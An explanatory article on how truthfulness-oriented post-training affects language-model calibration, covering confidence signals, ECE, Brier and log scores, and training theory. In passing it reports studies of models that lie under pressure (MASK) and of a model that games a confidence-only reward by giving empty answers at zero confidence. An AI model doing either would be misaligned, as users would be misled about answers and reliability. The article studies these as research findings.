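# Does Making Language Models More Truthful Preserve or Damage Their Calibration?

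## What truthfulness, honesty and calibration mean for a language model

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It answers a question one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A model trained only to predict text is called a base model. In post-training, developers train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer or that a checker marks correct. One aim of post-training is to make the model state fewer falsehoods. Another is to make it calibrated, which means, for example, that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Efforts to reduce false statements can improve or worsen calibration.

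Suppose a base model is asked for the capital of Australia. It answers Sydney with 50% confidence, and it is right about half the time on geography questions of that difficulty. After post-training, the same model correctly answers Canberra with 99% confidence. But it now states 99% confidence on all similar questions and gets only 60% of them right. The model has become more accurate but less well calibrated. The Canberra answer alone isn't enough to detect this, because calibration is a property of many answers taken together.

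Measured cases look much like that invented example. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The base version chose the right option 49% of the time and the post-trained version 58%. The average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy was 0.06 for the base version and 0.42 for the post-trained version.

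### Three properties that come apart

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) defines a system as truthful if whatever it states is true, honest if it believes whatever it states, and "undeluded" if whatever it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can still say false things. In practice these properties are matters of degree, so a model's truthfulness is how often its statements are true. A system that states nothing counts as truthful under the definition, so developers can raise a model's truthfulness by training it to decline questions.

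Honesty is harder to measure because it requires some account of what a model believes, and Evans and colleagues thought it unclear whether systems like GPT-3 had beliefs at all. Experimenters therefore use stand-ins for belief. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), one prompt elicits the model's belief and another pressures it to say something else. The second answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the first. The benchmark separately checks the belief against the facts, and larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly divides false statements into capability failures, where the model's belief is wrong, and dishonesty, where the statement departs from the belief.

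Honesty also covers how sure the model sounds. *MetaFaith* (2025) takes the sentence "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" and splits it into two assertions, of which only the second carries a hedge. Each gets a decisiveness score, for how sure it sounds, and an intrinsic confidence, for how sure the model is by some internal measure. The faithfulness of the response is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

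If the decisiveness scores were 1.0 and 0.6 and the intrinsic confidences were 1.0 and 0.9, the result would be 1 − (0 + 0.3)/2 = 0.85. Current models typically get 0.5 to 0.7 on a version of this score averaged evenly over confidence levels, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), which calls the alignment weak. Some researchers call this property "faithful calibration", but as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out, it differs from calibration in the ordinary sense. It compares the model's words with its internal confidence, whereas calibration compares that confidence with the facts.

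The literature uses the word "honesty" inconsistently. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, used it as an umbrella term that includes truthfulness and calibration. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, used it mostly to mean calibrated confidence. A claim that a method makes models "more honest" may therefore rest on measurements of truthfulness, calibration or both.

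A model can have any one of the properties without the other two. The numbers in this table are made up to show how.

| Model | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Share right | Has only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recites approved answers that conflict with its own internal estimate | 30% | 60% | 95% | Truthfulness |
| Repeats an out-of-date encyclopedia | 95% | 95% | 40% | Honesty |
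| States the same figure every time | 90% on a third of questions, near 0% on the rest | 30% | 30% | Calibration |

A model can give a false answer with high or low confidence, and low confidence gives the reader some warning. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked two versions of one model who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. The version trained only to get answers right named Laurence C. Smith with 100% confidence. The version also trained on its confidence named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25% confidence, after noting that the name was not well known in the field.

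### Where confidence can be read

Token probability is the only signal of confidence that a model produces without being asked for one. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so long answers score low simply because they are long. Researchers often correct for this by using the geometric mean instead. For example, a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. The model also has to divide its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Kadavath and colleagues avoided this by giving the model lettered options and measuring the probability of each letter.

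The probability a model assigns to an answer also depends heavily on the text before it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five models on four datasets, keeping each answer fixed and changing only what came before it. The answers had an average token probability of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. They looked underconfident in 18 of the 20 model-dataset combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt.

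Measuring agreement among repeated samples avoids the wording problem. Ni and colleagues took the model's most likely answer, drew twenty more at random, and counted how many meant the same thing as the first, so 14 matches out of 20 would give a confidence of 0.7. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups the samples by meaning and computes how spread out they are across the groups. Both measure how consistently a model answers, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Alignment Paradox* that about 68% of post-trained models' near-certain errors came back as the same false name on resampling. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers fairly well in base models but hardly better than chance after instruction tuning.

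A model can also judge its own answer. Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True), the probability a model assigns to the token for "true" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is true or false. Their models' P(True) values were well calibrated when the prompt contained worked examples and less so without them. Differences in length and phrasing matter less with this method because every answer is scored on the same one-token choice.

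Stated confidence is what a user sees. A typical prompt, the one in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), shows the model its answer and asks for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). But the confidence a model reports depends heavily on how one asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) put the same questions to five Qwen2.5 models in three formats: a number, a verbal label, and a choice to answer or pass. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25. In the third format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0, so answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the cases where they had stated 90 or more, which means that either the stated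 number or the pass misreported their chance of being right.

Finally, researchers can ignore the model's output and train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute to produce an answer). When a probe estimates whether an answer is correct, that estimate is the model's internal confidence. Researchers need to check both the labels used to train the probe and what the probe detects. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether repeated samples would disagree. On factual recall, in 9 of 11 combinations of model and dataset, a classifier given only the question's words did at least as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked. Such a probe may be detecting which questions look hard rather than which ones the model can answer.

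Different measures of a model's confidence can give very different results. For the base version of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.06 for token probabilities, 0.02 for P(True) and 0.46 for a stated percentage. Training probably explains much of the difference. Learning to predict text pushes token probabilities toward the frequencies found in text. A stated percentage is itself generated text, and nothing in that training ties it to how often the model is right. Post-training can then change one signal without changing another. For instance, a reward for correct answers puts no direct pressure on the percentage the model writes afterward. Models that reason at length have usually committed to an answer before they write the final version, and Damani and colleagues found that this inflates the answer's token probability.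 Saying that a model is well calibrated has no definite meaning unless the signal is specified, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, ask evaluators to name the signal they test in every evaluation.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check a model's calibration, researchers collect many of its answers, mark each one right or wrong, and sort them into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

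Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average distance from the diagonal, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 90% confidence and 40 with 60% confidence. It gets 45 of the first group right, or 75%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. It gets 26 of the second group right, or 65%, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

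If all 100 answers are put into a single group, average confidence is 78%, accuracy is 71%, and the ECE drops to 0.07, although the model has not changed. It was overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other, so pooling them partly cancels the errors. Researchers also choose bins differently. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin, while many others use bins of equal width. These choices can affect which method looks better when the results are close. On one set of 842 answers, Ghosh and colleagues found an ECE of 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.050 for a probe with 15 bins, but nearly equal values of 0.033 and 0.034 with 10 bins. Still, binning matters less than how researchers measure confidence. Kim and Kang found that changing the method of computing ECE moved their comparison of stated confidence and token probability by at most 0.027, whereas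 changing the text before the answer moved it by 0.287 on average.

A worse defect is that a model can get a good ECE by being uninformative. If the model above stated 71% for every answer, all 100 would fall in one group with no gap between confidence and accuracy. Its ECE would be exactly zero, but nobody could use its confidence to pick out the 29 wrong answers. Something similar happened with the 842 answers, of which 28% were right. After rescaling, stated confidence had the lowest ECE of the three signals tested, largely because it stayed near the average accuracy. Agreement among samples had about twice the ECE (0.070 with 15 bins) but also about twice the resolution, which means it was much better at separating cases with different accuracy.

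A model that states about the same confidence on every question can also appear well calibrated if that confidence happens to match its accuracy. Damani and colleagues trained a model with rewards only for correct answers, and it stated 85% to 100% confidence on everything. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, an easy set where it was right 91% of the time, but 0.88 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions where it was right 12% of the time. They also trained a model with rewards only for the accuracy of its confidence. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which gave it an ECE of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%.

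ECE should therefore be reported with other metrics. Accuracy reveals when a model gives empty answers. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, reveals when confidence is constant. The overconfident model's AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance, on both CommonsenseQA and SimpleQA. But AUROC doesn't measure calibration, since adding the same amount to every confidence leaves it unchanged. The Brier and log scores each combine calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones in a single number.

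### The interventions and the question

Developers have several ways of pushing a model toward true answers:

- Preference training teaches a model to produce answers that people, or a model of their judgments, rate above the alternatives; the main methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO).
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) pays the model for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one.
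- Factuality fine-tuning continues training on answers that developers have selected or ranked for factual accuracy.
- Training to abstain gives partial credit for "I don't know", for example half the reward of a correct answer.
- Decoding changes leave the model as it is and alter how it picks tokens, for instance by subtracting the scores of a middle layer from those of the last.
- Activation editing, of which inference-time intervention is the best-known case, changes the model's activations while it runs, usually along a direction associated with true statements.

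Whether one of these interventions "damages calibration" can't be answered without specifying the test data and the model used for comparison. In experiments by Damani and colleagues, RLVR on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, cut the ECE of stated confidence on that set from 0.53 to 0.37. The model's confidence was already far too high, and accuracy moved closer to it by rising from 40% to 63%. On six other datasets, where accuracy barely changed, the same training raised the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46. A comparison with the base model also includes the effects of any earlier post-training, while a comparison with an already overconfident model can make a harmful step look harmless.

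To test whether making a model more truthful preserves or damages its calibration, researchers need to specify how they measure confidence, which questions they use, and which earlier model they compare against. They can then check whether the intervention brought the model's confidence closer to how often it is right, and whether the model still tends to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

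## What scoring rules show about accuracy and calibration

A scoring rule grades a stated probability against what then happened. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed one for weather forecasters. He worried that forecasters who knew how their office graded them would play the system and forecast something other than what they expected. For a language model, the event in question is "this answer is right". Write q for the model's confidence in an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The two most common scores are

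Brier score = average of (q − y)²

log score = average of −ln(q) for right answers and −ln(1 − q) for wrong ones

Lower is better for both scores. Brier's original formula counted the squared error once for "rain" and again for "no rain", so it ran from 0 to 2. The version above runs from 0 to 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) traces the log score back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992). Good was looking for a way to get people to give accurate probabilities.

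A hypothetical model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 30 of them right. It gives the other 50 with 80% confidence and gets 40 right. Its accuracy is 70% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. In the first group, each right answer adds 0.4² = 0.16 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.6² = 0.36, for a total of 12. The second group adds 8, so the Brier score is 20/100 = 0.20. The log score, averaged over the same 100 answers, is about 0.587.

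### Why the true probability gets the best score

Gneiting and Raftery call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Both scores above are strictly proper.

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports q. The squared error is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected Brier score is

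p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The report has no effect on the second term, and the first term is zero only when q = p.

The expected log score is −p ln(q) − (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected score is therefore lowest when q equals p.

Some plausible scores fail this test, such as the distance between confidence and outcome, |q − y|. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected distance of 0.42, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. Training a model to minimize that distance would push it to claim certainty whenever its answer was more likely right than wrong.

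Accuracy can be treated as a scoring rule. Gneiting and Raftery discuss the zero-one score, which gives full marks whenever the outcome with the highest forecast probability occurs. It is proper but not strictly proper. If the probability p of an event is 0.7, every report above 0.5 has the same expected score, whether it is 0.51 or 0.99.

In practice, the probability p that a particular answer is right is the share of right answers among all the cases that the predictor can't tell apart. Canberra either is or isn't the capital of Australia, so once the model has given its answer, the objective probability is 0 or 1. Damani and colleagues explain in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computation can still be uncertain about it.

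A model that writes its confidence as text has to pick one number from a list. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) scores the model by averaging the squared errors of all the numbers from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. By the formula above, the expected squared error for the number i is (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected average is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to 100p, such as 67 when p is 0.667.

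### How the two scores treat a confident error

The scores agree on the best report but differ a lot on how bad the others are. These are the penalties for a single wrong answer:

| Confidence in the wrong answer | Brier penalty | Log penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | infinite |

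Gneiting and Raftery review a result that explains the difference. It can be illustrated with a population of users, each of whom acts on an answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t. A user loses t by acting on a wrong answer and 1 − t by passing up a right one, so t is the break-even point. If users with every threshold between 0 and 1 count equally, their total loss is proportional to the Brier score. If each threshold has weight 1/(t(1 − t)), the total is the log score. That weight is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, so the log score gives far more weight to users with extreme thresholds, such as those who act only when nearly certain.

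This makes the log score the better choice for someone who cares about the difference between 99% and 99.9%. But it is awkward to use with stated confidence, because language models often give 100%, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes the average infinite. Researchers can cap confidence below 100%, but then the result depends on the cap. The penalty for a wrong answer given at 100% is 4.6 if the cap is 99% and 6.9 if it is 99.9%. Damani and colleagues also needed a bounded score for their training method, which adds a scoring rule to a reward for correct answers. With the log score, a wrong answer can receive a higher total reward than a right one.

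### Splitting the Brier score into three parts

The Brier score mixes calibration with other things. Murphy (1973) separated them in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, and Siegert later gave a much shorter derivation in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. The derivation here reuses the algebra from the propriety proof.

Sort the answers into groups with the same confidence. Each group has its own share w of all the answers, its own confidence c and its own accuracy a. Within a group, a share a of the answers has squared error (1 − c)² and the rest have c². That is the same expression as before with a in place of p and c in place of q, so the group's average score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over the groups gives

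Brier = sum of w(c − a)² + sum of w × a(1 − a)

Call the overall accuracy A. The average of a over the groups is A, and the average of a² is A² plus the sum of w(a − A)². The second sum above is therefore A(1 − A) minus the sum of w(a − A)², and

Brier = sum of w(c − a)² − sum of w(a − A)² + A(1 − A)

Brier = reliability term − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability term measures miscalibration, as the ECE does, but it squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy instead of taking their absolute values. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups with different confidence, and it lowers the score. If answers at 60% and 80% confidence are right equally often, resolution is zero.

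Despite its name, the "uncertainty" term depends only on how often the model is right, not on how unsure it is. The term is 0.25 when accuracy is 50% and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 0% or 100%. It equals the Brier score a model would get by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Brier's example had ten forecasts and three rainy days. On the modern scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095.

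For the model with 100 answers, the two groups have accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, with an average of 0.7. Resolution is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.01, uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and reliability is zero. The Brier score is 0.21 − 0.01 + 0 = 0.20, as before.

Siegert's derivation lets us also read the terms as differences between scores. The reliability term is how much the score improves when we replace each confidence with the accuracy of its group. Resolution is how much better those corrected confidences score than the constant forecast does. The same method therefore works for other scoring rules. For the log score, the example has an uncertainty of 0.611 and a resolution of 0.024, and subtracting resolution from uncertainty gives 0.587.

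With real data, researchers usually have to put confidences into bins, and the three terms no longer add up exactly if answers in the same bin have different confidences. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, found mismatches of 0.003 to 0.006 for stated confidence. The choice of method can matter more when there are few cases. Siegert decomposed the score for 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the previous one, and got a reliability term of 0.022 with five bins but 0.010 with a smooth curve.

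### The same model after training

Now suppose a developer trains the model to be right more often and gives it the same 100 questions. It gets 75 right but states 95% confidence on every answer. All the answers fall in one group, so resolution is zero. The ECE is 0.95 − 0.75 = 0.20, and the reliability term is 0.20² = 0.04. Uncertainty has dropped to 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so the Brier score is 0.1875 − 0 + 0.04 = 0.2275.

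The developer then notices the overconfidence and restates every answer at 75%. The table compares the three versions.

| | Before training | After training | After training, restated at 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Brier score | 0.20 | 0.2275 | 0.1875 |
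| Log score | 0.587 | 0.787 | 0.562 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Training made the model more truthful but worse calibrated, and both scores got worse. The Brier score rose by 14% and the log score by 34%. If the model had stated 99% confidence instead of 95%, the Brier score would have been 0.245 and the log score 1.159, about twice the log score before training.

The restated version beats the original on accuracy, Brier score and log score, and ties on ECE, but its confidence no longer helps identify which answers are wrong. Before training, there were 70 × 30 = 2,100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer had the higher confidence in 800 pairs and the same confidence in 1,000. Since ties count half, the AUROC was 1,300/2,100 = 0.62. After training, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition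 of Proper Scores*, remarks that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if resolution isn't required. Zhu and Ebert point out in their notes on verifying forecasts that a statistical correction can fix reliability but can't improve resolution.

How much the loss matters depends on what users do with the answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 2, and a pass scores 0. With the original model, the best policy is to accept only the answers at 80%, which earns 40 − 20 = 20 points. Accepting every answer from the restated model earns 75 − 50 = 25, so the user is better off after training. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead, the same policies earn 40 − 30 = 10 with the original model and 75 − 75 = 0 with the restated one. The original model is better for users whose break-even point lies between 70% and 80%, and the restated model is better for users below that range.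 Above it, neither model gives an answer worth accepting. The Brier score averages over all these users and is better for the restated model.

Leaving the confidence at 95% would be worse for cautious users. Someone who gains 1 point for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one should accept only answers with confidence above 91%. They would have rejected all of the original model's answers and scored 0. If they trusted the trained model's 95%, they would accept all of its answers and score 75 − 250 = −175.

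Low resolution isn't always a defect in the model, though. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) notes that even perfect predictions score close to the uncertainty term if the true probabilities are all close to the average. If every question in a test set is equally hard for a model, its confidence can do little to separate the questions it gets right from those it gets wrong.

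### Comparing scores when accuracy changes

A lower Brier score doesn't prove better calibration. The restated model's score fell from 0.20 to 0.1875, even though its reliability term didn't change and its resolution fell. The score improved only because higher accuracy reduced the uncertainty term.

The same thing happens in real measurements. Xi and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to estimate whether the model's answers were right. The probe's Brier score was slightly better on SimpleQA (0.076) than on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions (0.081), even though the probe was less well calibrated on SimpleQA (a reliability term of 0.019 against 0.001) and far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (a resolution of 0.004 against 0.116). The model got only about 7% of SimpleQA questions right, which made the uncertainty term 0.061, against 0.197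 for TriviaQA. Stating low confidence throughout is enough to get a good Brier score on questions that a model nearly always gets wrong.

The Brier score also doesn't reward accuracy as such. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which judges the calibration of fifteen models by their Brier scores, uses a baseline of 0.1875 for calibrated random guessing, which means guessing among four options and stating 25% each time. The restated model gets exactly the same score, although it is right three times as often. The benchmark's human tester got 70.5% of the questions right and had a Brier score of 0.105, about the same as the best models. A tester with the same accuracy who stated 70.5% on every question would have been perfectly calibrated but scored worse, at 0.208. The human's good score therefore came mostly from resolution and is weak evidence about calibration.

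These problems don't arise when the confidence signals being compared rate the same answers, because the uncertainty term is then the same for all of them. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which compares several ratings that a model can give of its own work, omits the term for this reason. Ghosh and colleagues likewise scored the same 842 answers with three signals. Stated confidence had a low ECE but the worst Brier score, at 0.171, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.147 for agreement among samples. Resolution determined this order, since it ranged from 0.032 to 0.064 while the reliability terms were all below 0.01.

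Comparing a model before and after training is harder. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests models on prediction markets, averages the difference between two models' squared errors over the markets that both forecast. This removes the noise from differences in question difficulty. On a prediction market, both models forecast the same event, but when two versions of a model answer the same question, each states confidence in its own answer, and one answer may be right while the other is wrong. Pairing the questions still helps, but it doesn't remove the effect of higher accuracy on the score.

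A skill score partly solves this by comparing each version with the constant forecast for its own accuracy:

skill = 1 − Brier / uncertainty

The original model has a Brier skill score of 0.05, the trained one −0.21 and the restated one 0. This ranking matches the changes in their confidence, whereas the restated version ranks first on raw Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery caution that skill scores are generally not proper even when the underlying score is. But for the Brier skill score, the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so this matters little in a test with thousands of answers.

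ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises toward a fixed high confidence. A model that states 95% confidence on every answer cuts its ECE from 0.40 to 0.20 when its accuracy improves from 55% to 75%. Something similar explains the drop in ECE that Damani and colleagues found on HotpotQA after training with rewards only for correct answers. The trained model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be if it stated 100% confidence on every answer. Given the base model's accuracy and ECE, the base model's average confidence can't have been above about 93%. So confidence apparently rose during training, and ECE improved only because accuracy rose more.

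Higher accuracy can also worsen some of a model's scores. If training corrects five of the errors in the 60% group of the original 100 answers and leaves every confidence unchanged, accuracy rises to 75%, but the answers given 60% confidence are now right 70% of the time. ECE goes from 0 to 0.05, resolution from 0.01 to 0.0025 and AUROC from 0.62 to 0.57, while the Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.19. Calibration gets worse here because the model becomes underconfident, which is a different problem from the one in the table. Reporting average confidence before and after training would show the difference.

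Sample size can also distort the comparison. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 TriviaQA answers. When they drew ten samples of 500 from the same answers, the ECE ranged from 0.028 to 0.053. With fewer answers per bin, each bin's accuracy is noisier, and this noise raises ECE even when calibration hasn't changed, because ECE takes absolute values. AUROC and the Brier score were more stable. An ECE from a small test therefore shouldn't be compared with one from a large test.

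A study of a truthfulness intervention should report accuracy, ECE, a proper score and AUROC together, since each one alone would miss something in the 100-answer example. The results are easiest to interpret when accuracy barely changes. On the six datasets outside its training set, the same model's accuracy barely changed, but its Brier score rose from 0.41 to 0.46, its ECE also rose, and its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. The change in accuracy can't explain those differences, so the training must have made the model's confidence worse.

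## Why the training objective affects calibration: the theoretical arguments

Text prediction trains a model with the log score. At each position in a document, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Over a document, these penalties sum to −ln of the probability that the model gave to the whole document. The log score is strictly proper, so a model with the lowest possible loss would match the true probabilities of text and be perfectly calibrated. No real model achieves that loss, but calibration is a much weaker requirement than matching the true probabilities.

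### Why text prediction tends to produce calibration

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is close to calibrated if no simple adjustment of its output probabilities would lower its loss by much. This condition is weaker than reaching the global optimum. They also prove that nearly calibrated predictors nearly meet the condition. Both results use a measure of calibration that smooths over neighboring confidence levels.

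A short version of the argument for language models comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Take the group of all texts to which the model gives a probability above some cutoff. Let m be the total probability the model gives to that group, and f the share of real text that falls in it. Now multiply the probability of every text in the group by a factor s, and divide all the probabilities by sm + 1 − m so that they still sum to one. This changes the average loss by

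change in loss = −f ln(s) + ln(sm + 1 − m)

At s = 1, where nothing has changed, the slope of this expression is m − f, so if m and f differ, some rescaling lowers the loss. For example, if the model gives the group 0.7 and its real share is 0.6, the best factor is about 0.64, which brings the model's total down to 0.6 and cuts the loss by about 0.023. A model with such a gap has not yet minimized its loss, provided it is flexible enough to make the adjustment.

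This is a weak form of calibration because it concerns a single cutoff, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) covers all confidence levels. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model assigning every text the same probability would be calibrated in this sense despite having learned nothing about the language.

### From tokens to meanings

The argument so far applies to exact strings, but a model can give the same answer by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore groups the possible responses to a question into classes with the same meaning. The model's confidence is the total probability of the responses in its most probable class. The model is calibrated in this sense if its confidence matches how often that class is correct, so that answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of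 the time.

They prove that the model is calibrated exactly when no rule of a certain kind would lower its log loss. Such a rule multiplies the probability of every response in the largest class by a factor that depends on the model's confidence in that class.

But a language model can only apply such a rule one token at a time, beginning with the first. Suppose a model starts its response with "Paris" 50% of the time, "The" 30% and "Rome" 20%, and two thirds of the responses that start with "The" go on to name Paris. Its confidence in Paris is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. To lower this to 0.6, the model has to change the three first-token probabilities to about 0.43, 0.30 and 0.27. The general formula is

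new probability of a token ∝ old probability × (1 + (k − 1)g)

where k is the factor applied to the class (0.64 here) and g is the chance that the response will end up in the class once the model has written that token. To get "The" right, the model needs some internal estimate of the two thirds. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can make the whole adjustment if it has access to these chances.

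The theory therefore predicts that a model will be calibrated about the meanings of its answers if it was trained with the log loss, if the questions resemble its training text, and if it can easily estimate, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed. Base models that answer directly should meet these conditions. Reward training uses a different objective from the log loss, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from models trained this way, though it doesn't rule it out. Models that reason step by step usually can't predict their final answer before reasoning, so they may be miscalibrated even without reward training.

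To test this, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of math problems and two sets of factual questions, and drew 50 responses to each question. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and small models did about as well as large ones. Many post-trained models were overconfident. A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example responses with the log loss stayed fairly well calibrated, but it was significantly miscalibrated after direct preference optimization (DPO). Base models were underconfident when they reasoned through math problems. Their most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up well under 100% of the responses.

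Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For five base models, the researchers trained a small add-on to produce the model's own final answers immediately, without reasoning or phrasing. The add-on only had to match the model's distribution of answers, whether or not those answers were correct. The harder the distribution was to match, the worse the original model's calibration tended to be. This supports the theory, but there were only 15 combinations of model and response style, and the hard-to-match ones were the step-by-step responses plus the smallest model answering in sentences.

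The equivalence between calibration and the loss condition is a theorem, but the claim that training uses up every easily learned improvement is an assumption. Image classifiers are sometimes badly overconfident, even though developers also train them with the log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to when developers stop training. Developers of language models stop before the loss on unseen data starts to rise, while developers of classifiers often continue because accuracy is still improving. If that is right, pursuing accuracy can damage calibration even when the training objective stays the same.

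Text prediction also calibrates a model to its training text, some of which is false. If 70% of the documents that address a question repeat a misconception, the model minimizes its loss by giving the misconception a 70% probability. So Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect their result to hold on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. A base model may be badly calibrated on such questions, and training it toward the truth could improve both accuracy and calibration.

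### What a reward for correct answers does

Suppose a model faces many questions that look alike to it. Each has two candidate answers, and the one the model prefers is right 60% of the time, the other 40%. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability q and earns 1 point for being right, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

The calibrated choice, q = 0.6, earns 0.52, but q = 1 earns the most, 0.60. Training therefore pushes the token probability toward 100% for an answer that is right 60% of the time. Sampled answers become more accurate, rising from 52% to 60%. But a user who always took the model's most likely answer was already getting 60%, so that user loses the calibrated confidence without any gain in accuracy.

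Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if one response has the highest reward, a model that maximizes expected reward puts all its probability on it. This happens even if the reward is perfect and the model has tried every response. They mention the loss of well-calibrated uncertainty estimates as one reason this matters.

How quickly a model approaches this extreme is a separate matter. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that adjusts one score per answer by following the gradient of expected reward. For answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂, they find

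rate of change of ln(p₁/p₂) = p₁a₁ − p₂a₂

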